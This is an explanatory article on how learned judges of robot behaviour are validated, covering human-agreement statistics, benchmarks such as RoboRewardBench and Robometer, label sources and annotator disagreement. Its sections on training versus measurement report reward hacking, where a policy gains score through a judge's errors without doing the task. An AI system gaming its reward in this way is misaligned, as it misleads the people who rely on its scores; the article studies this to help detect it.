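# How learned judges of robot behaviour are validated: human agreement, policy performance and reward hacking

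## Learned judges of robot behaviour and their two uses

A learned judge of robot behaviour is a model that scores how well a robot's attempt at a task went, given a description of the task and a record of the attempt, usually camera video. Researchers use these scores to train robots and to measure how good the trained robots are. Many such judges now exist, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods that draw on large pretrained models. A robot trained or graded by a bad judge can look much better than it is.

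### Why robots need judges

A robot's policy is the program that turns its camera images and other sensor readings into movements. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy. A common way to produce a policy is imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task many times and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces their movements. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy beyond what imitation achieves, as *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) notes, but it needs rewards that capture both progress and failure.

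Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}^\pi$ is the average over the policy's rollouts. Only $r_t$ specifies the task in this formula, so if the reward is wrong, the policy that maximises it may be wrong too, however well the training algorithm works.

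In a simulator, the reward for the instruction "open the middle drawer" is a line of code, because the physics engine stores the position of every drawer. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot this task and counted a success when it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A real kitchen has no such record, so success has to be judged by people or from camera images. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, explains that exact success tests are confined to simulation because a physics engine supplies an object's exact position and orientation, whereas perception on real hardware only estimates them. Camera images also give only partial evidence. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with the gripper uncertain, as *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues,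 2026) points out, and the robot's own arm may block the view.

A person can usually tell whether a drawer is open, but evaluating and training robots requires many such checks. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy, with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour. People spent that time resetting scenes, running the policies and recording the results. This was for one comparison of finished policies, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt throughout training.

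Most current judges therefore build on a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images or video together with text. A VLM has already learned from internet-scale data what a drawer looks like and what "open" means, so nobody has to program this for each new task. That general knowledge may not be precise enough to reward a robot, and Lee and colleagues built their benchmark because they doubted that it was.

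### One instruction, several kinds of score

The simplest output is a verdict of success or failure, and a judge that gives one is called a success detector. For the task "open the middle drawer", it receives the video, or only the last frame, and returns yes or no, sometimes with a probability. It gives the same verdict to a robot that nearly opened the drawer and to one that never moved.

A graded score separates the two. Lee and colleagues score the state at the end of the rollout from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no change relevant to the goal, so the drawer is still shut. A 2 is a small but insufficient change, such as a drawer opened a crack. A 3 is good progress that violates major requirements, a 4 misses a single minor requirement, and a 5 satisfies every requirement. The robot that opens the upper drawer shows where the scale is ambiguous. The middle drawer has not moved, which points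 to a 1, but a lenient grader might give a 3 for properly opening the wrong drawer.

The scale a judge uses affects how well policies train on its predictions. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained a VLM to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five steps, and then trained policies on each type of prediction. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure reward did clearly worse. The continuous and five-step versions hardly differed, and the team chose five steps because people find them easier to label consistently.

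Other judges give a progress score for every frame of the video, typically between 0 and 1. For the drawer, the score might rise as the gripper reaches the handle, rise further during the pull and end at 1. It should fall if the drawer slides shut again. Scoring progress is harder than recognising success because progress depends on what has already happened, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. A frame with the gripper on the handle of a closed drawer may come just before the pull, or just after the robot has closed the drawer again. Some models return only the change in progress between two moments, which is positive when the drawer moves out and negative when it moves back.

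A preference compares two videos. Given two attempts at the middle drawer, the judge returns which one was better. Zhang and colleagues consider comparisons easier to supervise because models usually rank alternatives more reliably than they assign absolute numbers. However, a preference alone does not show whether the better attempt succeeded, since both may have failed. One judge can also combine several outputs. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that gives progress and success for each frame of a video and, when it receives a second video, a preference between the two.

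Other outputs include the number of seconds left until the task is complete. Liang and colleagues' survey sorts all these outputs by what they measure, because the same number can mean different things. A score of 0.8 may be the probability that the middle drawer is open, the share of the task that the robot has finished, or the probability that this video beats another.

### Steering training and measuring a policy

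A learned judge is called a reward model when its scores train a policy and a verifier when it decides whether an attempt succeeded. Averaging a verifier's verdicts over many rollouts gives an estimate of how good the policy is. The same network can fill both roles. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) noted in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* that a success signal can serve as a reward for learning or as a metric for selecting good policies.

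*AutoEval* uses a learned judge only to measure a policy, and the judge's output does not change that policy. A robot arm runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, a success classifier labels the final image, and a second policy resets the scene for the next trial. The classifier is a VLM that Zhou and colleagues tuned on about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes to collect. Its prompt for the drawer task is "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no". The system runs about 500 trials in 24 hours and calls a person about three times in that period.

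The two uses tolerate different errors because in reinforcement learning each verdict changes the policy. Suppose a judge's scores for the drawer attempts are noisy but unbiased, with independent errors. The typical error of the mean score over $n$ attempts is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many attempts halve it. Given enough rollouts, such a judge can measure a policy well.

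Real judges also have biases, which do not average out, but some biases still allow useful measurement. *OSCAR* (2026), a project on generating robot video, uses the language model GPT-5 instead of a human rater to label rollouts as successes or failures. *OSCAR* tested GPT-5 on 100 real clips, and it matched the human label on 78. It labelled 33 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures as successes, which gives an estimated success rate of 38% instead of 50%. If the same error rates held for every policy, the estimate for a policy with true success rate $s$ would be $0.66s + 0.10(1-s)$. That is too low for any policy that succeeds more than about 23% of the time, but it rises with $s$, so better policies would still rank higher. However, error rates may differ between policies, and a policy whose failures look more like successes to GPT-5 would get a better ranking than it deserves.

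When a judge supplies the reward, training can amplify the judge's rare mistakes. Suppose a policy has never opened the middle drawer, but once in a thousand attempts the arm stops in a position that the judge mistakes for success. This is harmless when the judge is used for measurement, since the estimated success rate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. When the judge is used for training, however, that attempt is the only one in a thousand that is rewarded, so training makes it more frequent. If each round of training doubled the odds of this outcome against all others, ten rounds would take it from one attempt in a thousand to about half of them. This can happen even if the policy has no information about how the judge works, as long as the mistake occurs during exploration and scores above the alternatives.

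Reward hacking means gaining score through a judge's errors. Something close to this happened in an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where the only reward for a nut-assembly task came from a vision-language model that returned success or failure. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Wan and colleagues argue that how reliable a judge must be depends on where the attempts it scores come from. When a judge filters a fixed collection of recordings or ranks finished policies, nobody produced the attempts with its scores in view, and its errors tend to average out. When a judge supplies a training reward, the attempts come from a search for high scores, and one rare region of wrong scores can be enough to make the reward useless. A judge that decides, while the robot is moving, whether the next action may go ahead must meet the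 same strict standard as a training reward. Liang and colleagues' survey similarly concludes that the harder a procedure optimises against a score, the more faithful the score has to be. Measurement therefore tolerates more error than training only if the policy under test did not itself train on the same judge.

### From success classifiers to general-purpose judges

Before learned judges, engineers wrote a reward for each task by hand, for example the distance to a target plus a condition for success. Classifiers that learn to recognise success from examples have also been used as rewards, a practice Luo and colleagues trace to work from 2018. Reward sketching followed in 2020. A person watches a recorded attempt and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task has got. A small set of these curves trains a model that then scores a much larger collection of recordings. Du and colleagues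 describe early learned judges as often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data, so a new camera position or an extra object on the table could mean collecting new labels.

Du and colleagues treated success detection as answering a question about a video. They gave a version of the VLM Flamingo a clip of eight frames and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and it answered yes or no. For the robot tasks, an episode counted as a success if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the last. The team tuned Flamingo on human labels from a simulated household, real robot manipulation and first-person videos of people. In the first two settings, it beat purpose-built detectors when tested with unfamiliar instructions or visual changes, but the videos of people remained difficult.

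Other groups used pretrained models with no extra training. Some used the similarity between a camera image and a text description of the goal as the reward. A method called GVL gives a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. The shuffling prevents the model from relying on the frames' order to give later ones higher scores.

The judges of 2025 and 2026 are mostly VLMs that researchers have trained further on robot data to cover many tasks and robots. The main obstacle is that robot datasets consist largely of successes, and a judge trained only on successes has little basis for recognising a failed attempt. RoboReward's developers made failures out of successes by pairing a video with an instruction it does not fulfil or by cutting the video short. Robometer learned from more than a million recordings, including many real failures.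 *Yuheng* (2026) describes both as predecessors of FLORA, a judge with 27 billion parameters that combines verdicts on the outcome with scores for individual steps. Companies now sell success detection as part of larger systems. Google DeepMind (2026) lists it among the specialities of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a reasoning model for robots from April 2026, and Hansen and Xu (2026) announced the model's successor in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

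### Three measures of a judge

Wan and colleagues find three measures of a judge's quality in the literature. Agreement is how closely the judge's scores match human labels, or some other independently established outcome (the ground truth), on a fixed set of existing rollouts. Downstream performance is the true success rate of a policy trained on the judge's scores. Robustness to reward hacking is how well those scores keep tracking the task while a policy or some other search pushes them upwards.

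In the middle-drawer example, measuring human agreement requires a few hundred recorded attempts and someone to label them. Measuring policy performance requires a full training run and then a count of how often the drawer is actually open. Checking for reward hacking requires someone to inspect the highest-scoring attempts and see which drawer the robot opened.

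## How agreement with human labels is measured

Several statistics can each summarise a judge's agreement with the human labels in a single number, but a judge can score well on one statistic and poorly on another.

### Success-or-failure verdicts

Four counts describe a judge that returns a verdict. True positives (TP) are successes that it labels as successes, and false negatives (FN) are successes that it labels as failures. False positives (FP) are failures that it labels as successes, and true negatives (TN) are failures that it labels as failures. The usual rates are

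$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

$$\text{true-positive rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The true-positive rate (also called recall) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.

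Suppose a policy opens the middle drawer in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Drawer not open | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The judge is right on 905 of 1,000 attempts, an accuracy of 90.5%. But only 95 of the 185 attempts it accepts as successes are real successes. Failures outnumber successes nine to one, so wrongly accepting a tenth of them adds 90 false successes. If training rewarded every accepted attempt, nearly half the rewards would go to failures. A judge that ignored the video and always returned "failure" would have an accuracy of 90%.

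For a policy with true success rate $s$, precision is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot s}{\text{TPR}\cdot s+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)},$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates above. A test set with many successes can therefore flatter a judge that will later score a weak policy. In the *OSCAR* check of GPT-5, half the clips were successes, and 33 of the 38 clips that GPT-5 accepted were real ones, a precision of 87%. With the same error rates and a policy that succeeds one time in ten, precision would drop to 42%. Accuracy would be 87.6%, below that of always answering "failure".

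Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates. In the drawer example, the judge accepts 18.5% of attempts and 10% succeed, so $p_e = 0.185\times0.10+0.815\times0.90=0.752$ and kappa is 0.62. A judge that always answers "failure" gets a kappa of 0. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on software agents that work on websites, reports both agreement and kappa for its judge. On the map website, the judge matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.69.

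Kappa still depends on how common success is. The table applies the same judge, with its 95% and 10% rates, to three policies.

| Policy's success rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "failure" | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 90% | 51.4% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 99% | 8.8% | 0.14 |

Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, which have different consequences. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, built a judge for simulated kitchen tasks that writes down the conditions for success before it examines the outcome. When it wrote them from the instruction alone, it agreed with people on 82.52% of 6,500 rollouts. Adding images of the initial scene and the target object raised agreement to 87.89%, because the judge rejected 7.81% of successes instead of 17.81%. But the false-positive rate rose slightly, from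 17.02% to 18.01%. Anyone choosing a reward model by accuracy would pick the second version, although it rewards more failures.

A judge that returns a probability or a progress score needs a threshold before it can give a verdict. AUROC avoids the choice by comparing every success with every failure:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

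Here $s_i$ is the score of success $i$, $s_j$ is the score of failure $j$, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of successes and failures, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. AUROC does not depend on the share of successes in the test set. It also does not measure whether a particular threshold works. If all successes score 0.53 and all failures score 0.51, AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 labels every failure a success.

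AUROC averages over failures, so it can hide a small group of failures that the judge scores too highly. Suppose 5% of the failures score above every success and the rest score below every success. AUROC is then 0.95, which most readers would consider good. But those 5% might all be attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and reinforcement learning would then favour opening the wrong drawer because it scores highest. Computing AUROC separately for each type of failure would reveal the problem.

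### Graded scores and rankings

For scores from 1 to 5, such as those of RoboRewardBench, Lee and colleagues use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the judge's score $\hat r_i$ and the label $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|.$$

MAE doesn't show whether the judge scored too high or too low, or whether it made many small errors or a few large ones. An MAE of 0.5 can mean that half the scores are off by one point, or that one in eight is off by four, for example because the judge gives a 5 to attempts in which the drawer never moved. MAE also depends on how the labels are distributed. A judge that always answers 3 has an MAE of 1.2 if all five scores are equally common, and a lower one if most labels are near the middle.

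Rank correlations ask only whether the judge puts rollouts in the right order. Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs. If judge and human order $C$ pairs the same way and $D$ pairs the opposite way, then for $n$ rollouts without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Human labels often have only a few levels, so ties are common, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for them. Spearman's $\rho$ replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Without ties it equals

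$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of rollout $i$. Both statistics run from −1 to 1, and both ignore distances. A judge that scores three rollouts 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 gets a perfect 1 if people scored them 1, 3 and 5.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, report the share $A$ of pairs that the judge orders the same way as the human evaluator, excluding pairs that the human scored equally. If the judge scores none of the remaining pairs equally, Kendall's $\tau$ on those pairs is $2A-1$, so agreement on 75% of pairs corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5.

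When a judge scores every frame, evaluators must combine each rollout's scores into one number before they can rank the rollouts. *The Right Kind of Wrong* averages predicted progress over the whole rollout, on the grounds that reinforcement learning also sums rewards over time. This average can rank a failed rollout above a successful one. A robot that quickly reaches 0.7 and then stalls averages about 0.7, whereas one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and finishes the task averages 0.5.

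### Which scoring errors change the best policy

Suppose each rollout receives one score at its end, without discounting, and the judge returns $ar+b$ instead of the correct score $r$, with $a>0$. A policy whose correct average score is $V$ then gets an average of $aV+b$ from the judge, so the policy with the highest $V$ still ranks first, however large the MAE is.

Suppose a bold policy opens the drawer fully in 90% of attempts and leaves it shut in the rest, so its correct average is $0.9\times5+0.1\times1=4.6$. A timid policy always stops just short of fully open, so its correct average is 4. A strict judge that subtracts one point from every correct score ranks them correctly, at 3.6 and 3.0. A lenient judge that is correct except that it gives the near miss a 5 rates them 4.6 and 5.0, so training on its scores favours the timid policy. On a test set in which 5% of rollouts are such near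 misses, the strict judge has an MAE of 1 and the lenient judge an MAE of 0.05.

A reward from Lyu and colleagues is also sensitive to errors at the top of its range. Their small judge, PROVE-Lite, returns a verdict $S$ (0 or 1) and a completion score $C$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $0.8S+0.2C$. The completion score is off by 0.165 on average, which changes the reward by only about 0.033. But PROVE-Lite wrongly accepts 6.21% of failures, and each of these receives a reward of at least 0.8 instead of at most 0.2.

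An offset is harmless only under the conditions above. If the judge rewards every frame and rollouts vary in length, adding 0.1 to each frame's reward gives longer rollouts a larger bonus, which may discourage the robot from finishing. Shrinking the scale leaves the best policy unchanged in theory but can give the training algorithm too little signal to learn from. *Event2Reward* (2026) compared several ways of training a progress model. The version that learned only from ordered pairs of frames was the best at scoring a lasting setback below an earlier, better state. But its predictions varied by only 0.0021 within a rollout on average, compared with 0.51 for a version that also learned progress values. With the fixed coefficient that converts progress into reward, differences that small would add almost nothing to the reward.

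### Value-order correlation

Frame-by-frame progress is hard to label, since nobody can say whether frame 40 of a drawer video is 45% or 50% complete. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, the paper that introduced GVL, assumed that an expert demonstration advances steadily, so that frame $t$ of $T$ has progress $t/T$. They then checked only the order. Value-order correlation is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time:

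$$\text{VOC}=\text{rank-correlation}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the predicted progress at frame $t$. It is 1 if the prediction always rises and −1 if it always falls. The measure needs no human labels and no policy training, which allowed the team to test GVL on 50 public robot datasets and 250 further two-armed tasks. On the RT-1 dataset GVL averaged 0.74, while asking the same VLM about one frame at a time gave −0.08.

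A judge can also get a high value-order correlation by returning values that rise with time, regardless of what the robot does. When Ma and colleagues showed the VLM frames in their original order instead of shuffled, it tended to return rising values whatever the video contained, and the correlations for successes and failures looked similar. A judge that returns $t/T$ for every video scores a perfect 1 on all of them, including one in which the robot never touches the drawer.

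A test set of only successful demonstrations cannot distinguish that judge from a perfect one. The same problem affects success-or-failure verdicts. Without failures, the false-positive rate and AUROC are undefined, and a judge that always answers "success" is 100% accurate. *TimeRewarder* (2025) reports value-order correlation on held-out expert videos, but warns that reward models trained only on successes may overrate the failures that arise when a policy explores. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a two-armed robot was asked to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores of all three reward models they tested kept rising.

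The correlation also does not show whether the judge takes the instruction into account. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, measured a correlation of 0.86 for the reward model Robometer on 497 successful episodes. In a separate test, they scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and normalised the scores so that each video's 20 scores added up to 1. On average, the correct instruction received 0.149 from Robometer and 0.42 from their own method, while guessing would give 0.05. A judge can therefore order frames quite well but be weak at identifying which task the robot was supposed to do.

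Correct predictions can lower value-order correlation. If the robot drops the object, predicted progress should fall, but then the predicted values no longer rise in the order of the frames. For this reason, *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) correlates predictions with reference progress that accounts for mistakes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) keeps value-order correlation for clean successes and checks retries separately, looking for a drop and a rebound. *RoboValue* (2026) tests whether the steepest drop coincides with the start of the error. It also compares rollouts that begin with the same failure and then continue in error, recover, or try to recover and fail. Ma and colleagues themselves note that value-order correlation suits tasks with a single natural order of frames, which wiping and stirring lack.

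Failed attempts contain usable information when the judge cannot rely on frame order. Ma and colleagues classified rollouts on six simulated tasks with 71% accuracy by treating a correlation below 0.5 as a sign of failure.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest label is a person's verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. In simulation, a programmed check can give the verdict instead, and researchers often treat the result as ground truth. Lyu and colleagues compared the checks built into the RoboCasa365 simulator with human labels and found that they matched on only 69.09% of rollouts. The checks accepted 22.32% of failures and rejected 37.16% of successes. One check accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser because it tested only the mug's position and whether the gripper had moved away. Agreement with simulator labels therefore shows that a judge reproduces the check's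 verdicts, which may differ from a person's.

Rubrics give finer labels. For their test set, Lee and colleagues had a human annotator check whether each proposed score was justified, and they discarded the examples that failed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes some of the borderline attempts that a judge has to score in use. In RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test robot policies, evaluators score rollouts from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those scores to their five-step scale.

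Partial credit can also come from milestones. *The Right Kind of Wrong* splits each simulated task into five: the robot touches the object, grips it firmly, lifts it or moves it part of the way, positions it, and finishes the task. A rollout that reaches the first $k$ in order receives $p=0.2k$. This rule makes labels automatic and repeatable, but it assumes one way of doing the task. If a robot pushed a lid off a pot without grasping it, the rule would give 0.2, although the pot is open. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark when each subtask begins and ends in real videos and derived progress from those boundaries. This method is more flexible, but it requires human time for every video.

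Elapsed time is the easiest source of progress labels to obtain and the least informative. *UR-VC* (2026) gives the example of a robot folding cloth. When its grasp slips, wrinkles return, but the time-based label keeps rising. After the paper's method corrected the labels using similar moments in other recordings, 13.4% of frames were followed by a loss of progress over the next second or two. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so labels can track time almost perfectly even when they include many losses of progress. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) adds that time labels make sense only if the scene looks different at every moment. In a test that deliberately broke this condition, images that looked the same had different labels, and the model learned nothing usable.

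### Disagreement between annotators

People watching the same rollout do not always agree, and robot studies do not consistently report how often they do. *The Right Kind of Wrong* compares judges on 250 human-labelled rollouts but does not report how often people agreed on the labels. In studies that report agreement, it is high on outcomes and lower on details. In *RoboLineage* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.0% of outcomes but on only 91.0% of the phases in which a failure occurred. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), annotators agreed on 92.5% of failure annotations, while annotations generated by Gemini overlapped with the final human reference by 82.2% on average.

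Quality ratings are more subjective. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful runs into high, medium and low quality with a kappa of 0.85. Studies with more raters often use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between rollouts. The value for an average over many raters says little about any one of them. *Eval-Actions* (2026), in which ten experts scored each episode from 1 to 10, gives 0.99 for the average and 0.88 for a single expert. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, had eight people rate 800 videos and report 0.951 for the average. If $R_k$ is the value for an average of $k$ raters, the value for one rater is

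$$R_1=\frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k},$$

which here gives about 0.71. A benchmark with one rater per video would be much noisier than the headline figure suggests. None of these studies gives a figure for frame-by-frame progress, where disagreement is probably larger.

How researchers handle disputed cases affects the comparison between a judge and human annotators. *Hippo* removed the six of 200 cases on which its annotators disagreed or reached no conclusion, and tested the judge on the other 194, which were presumably easier. *R^3* (2026), which trains robots to reason in language, compared judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 written responses rather than rollouts. The judges had kappas of 0.84 to 0.88, against 0.91 for the individual annotators. The annotators' figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

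Errors in the labels also limit the agreement that any judge can reach. Lyu and colleagues had a second annotator relabel 1,000 of their rollouts, and the two people agreed on 95.4%. Their judge matched the first annotator's labels on 96.83%, slightly more often than the two people agreed. If each annotator errs independently at the same rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of rollouts, and setting this to 4.6% gives $e\approx2.4\%$. A judge that was always right would then match the first annotator on about 97.6%, so less than a percentage point remains for measuring further improvement. If annotators tend to misread the same rollouts, a judge that learned their misreadings could score above 97.6% and be less accurate than one that scored below it.

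## What agreement benchmarks have found and what they leave untested

RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, compares 22 vision-language models as judges on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each model scored the end of every episode on the five-step scale. The best model was off by two thirds of a point on average. Whether that error is small enough depends partly on where the failures in the test set came from.

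### How RoboRewardBench gets its failures

A thousand of the episodes come from RoboArena, where robot policies succeeded or failed on their own. The other 1,831 come from 22 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Those demonstrations are all successful, so Lee and colleagues created failures from them in two ways.

Relabelling changes the instruction but keeps the video. In one example, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on a stove. The same video shows no success for the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" and partial progress for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans failures for scores 1 to 4, a small language model writes an instruction for each score, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. Clipping cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point, with the instruction unchanged.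 For example, a clipped video of a drawer task might end with the gripper on the handle.

The person who checked a test label saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which probably produced more agreement than blind scoring would have.

The written rules for GPT-5 mini are inconsistent about wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. They give handling the wrong object as an example of behaviour that scores 1, but elsewhere list wrong object identity among the errors that score 3. Another rule rejects examples whose instruction names a different main object from the one in the video, and this may have removed some wrong-object failures from the benchmark.

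### The scores and what drives them

Lee and colleagues trained their own judges, RoboReward 4B and 8B (4 and 8 billion parameters), starting from the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL and using 45,072 scored episodes built the same way as the test set. They kept the vision component fixed, trained the rest to predict the five-level score, and chose the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. The training and test data share many robots and laboratories but no task descriptions.

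The table gives the mean absolute error for some of the 22 models, so lower is better.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Demonstration datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.801 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
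| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |

These results are for models from 2025, and Google DeepMind has since released two successors to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The four models at the bottom of the full ranking had errors above 1.2, which is the error a model would get by always answering 3 if all five scores were equally common.

The overall error is the unweighted average of the errors on 23 subsets. RoboArena supplies 35% of the episodes but counts for only one twenty-third of the overall error, the same as a wheelchair-robot dataset with 19 test episodes. This weighting matters because RoboArena is the only subset with failures that policies produced themselves. Gemini 3 Pro ranks fifth overall but eighteenth on RoboArena, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B ranks fifteenth overall but fourth on RoboArena.

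GPT-5 mini's second place should also be treated with some caution, because the model helped to create and check the labels. It is well ahead of the larger GPT-5 on the demonstration datasets, but on RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, it drops to fifth, behind two open general-purpose models. This could be because GPT-5 mini benefited from agreeing with its own earlier judgements, or because it is better at the kinds of task in the demonstration datasets.

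RoboReward 8B leads by only 0.026. If the errors on single episodes have a standard deviation of about one point, the overall error has a standard error of about 0.024, so the lead is too small to settle which model is better.

Differences between subsets are much larger. RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.100 on one pick-and-place dataset and 1.394 on a dataset in which two arms handle a towel. All 22 models have an error of at least 1 on the towel tasks. Training on robot data sometimes made the judge worse. On Austin VIOLA, a dataset of household tasks such as making coffee, it raised the error of Qwen3-VL 8B from 0.700 to 1.200 and that of the smaller model from 0.600 to 1.933. A judge's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular robot.

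Lee and colleagues also examined individual mistakes that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made when judging their own robot. For the instruction "Pull the drawer out", the model gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. Asked to describe the failed attempt, it correctly listed the objects on the table but then reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box. It seems to have inferred the usual sequence of events from an approach that looked right.

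### Removing the artificial failures

The most informative experiment on RoboRewardBench concerns the training data. Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model again without some of the artificial failures.

| Training data | Overall error | RoboArena error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures at all | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Removing the artificial failures from the training data raises the overall error by about 70% but barely changes the error on RoboArena. The team concludes that RoboArena's real failures, which all come from one robot platform, do not teach a judge to recognise failures on other robots. A likely reason is that every demonstration in the reduced training set was labelled 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to any video that looked like those demonstrations.

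Training on artificial failures reduced the judge's error on the subsets whose test failures were made by the same methods. It made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real, so the experiment does not establish that artificial failures help a judge recognise real ones. The model may already have learned most of what it could from its 7,337 RoboArena examples. Testing whether artificial failures help when a judge lacks such examples would require real failures from the other robots, and RoboRewardBench has none.

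*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the benchmark's videos to test whether judges could pick which of two rollouts with the same instruction made more progress. On 500 such pairs, RoboReward 8B was right 81.4% of the time and Robometer 78.8%. Qwen 3.6 35B, a general model, was right 70.8% of the time when it gave discrete scores, and 87.4% when the scores were calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible score. Part of a judge's apparent weakness can therefore come from how researchers read its output.

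### Robometer in unfamiliar scenes

Developers mostly tested earlier judges on held-out parts of the training datasets, where the robot arms, camera angles or scenes were familiar. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues criticise this practice and test their own judge on new recordings from three universities.

Robometer starts from the 4B version of Qwen3-VL and trains on three objectives at once:

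$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal L_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress loss $\mathcal L_{\text{prog}}$ trains the model to predict the time-based label $t/T$ on successful demonstrations. The success loss $\mathcal L_{\text{succ}}$ trains it to recognise when the task is complete. Most failed attempts have no progress labels, so the model learns from them through the preference loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$, which only requires it to pick the better of two videos.

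Some pairs contrast a success with a worse attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and the video that does not match the instruction gets a progress target of 0. The remaining pairs contrast a demonstration with a copy in which part runs backwards, so that progress appears to be undone. All videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

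The training set has 1,059,370 recordings. About 140,000 of them belong to datasets that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those come from simulators. So real robot failures are a small part of even this collection.

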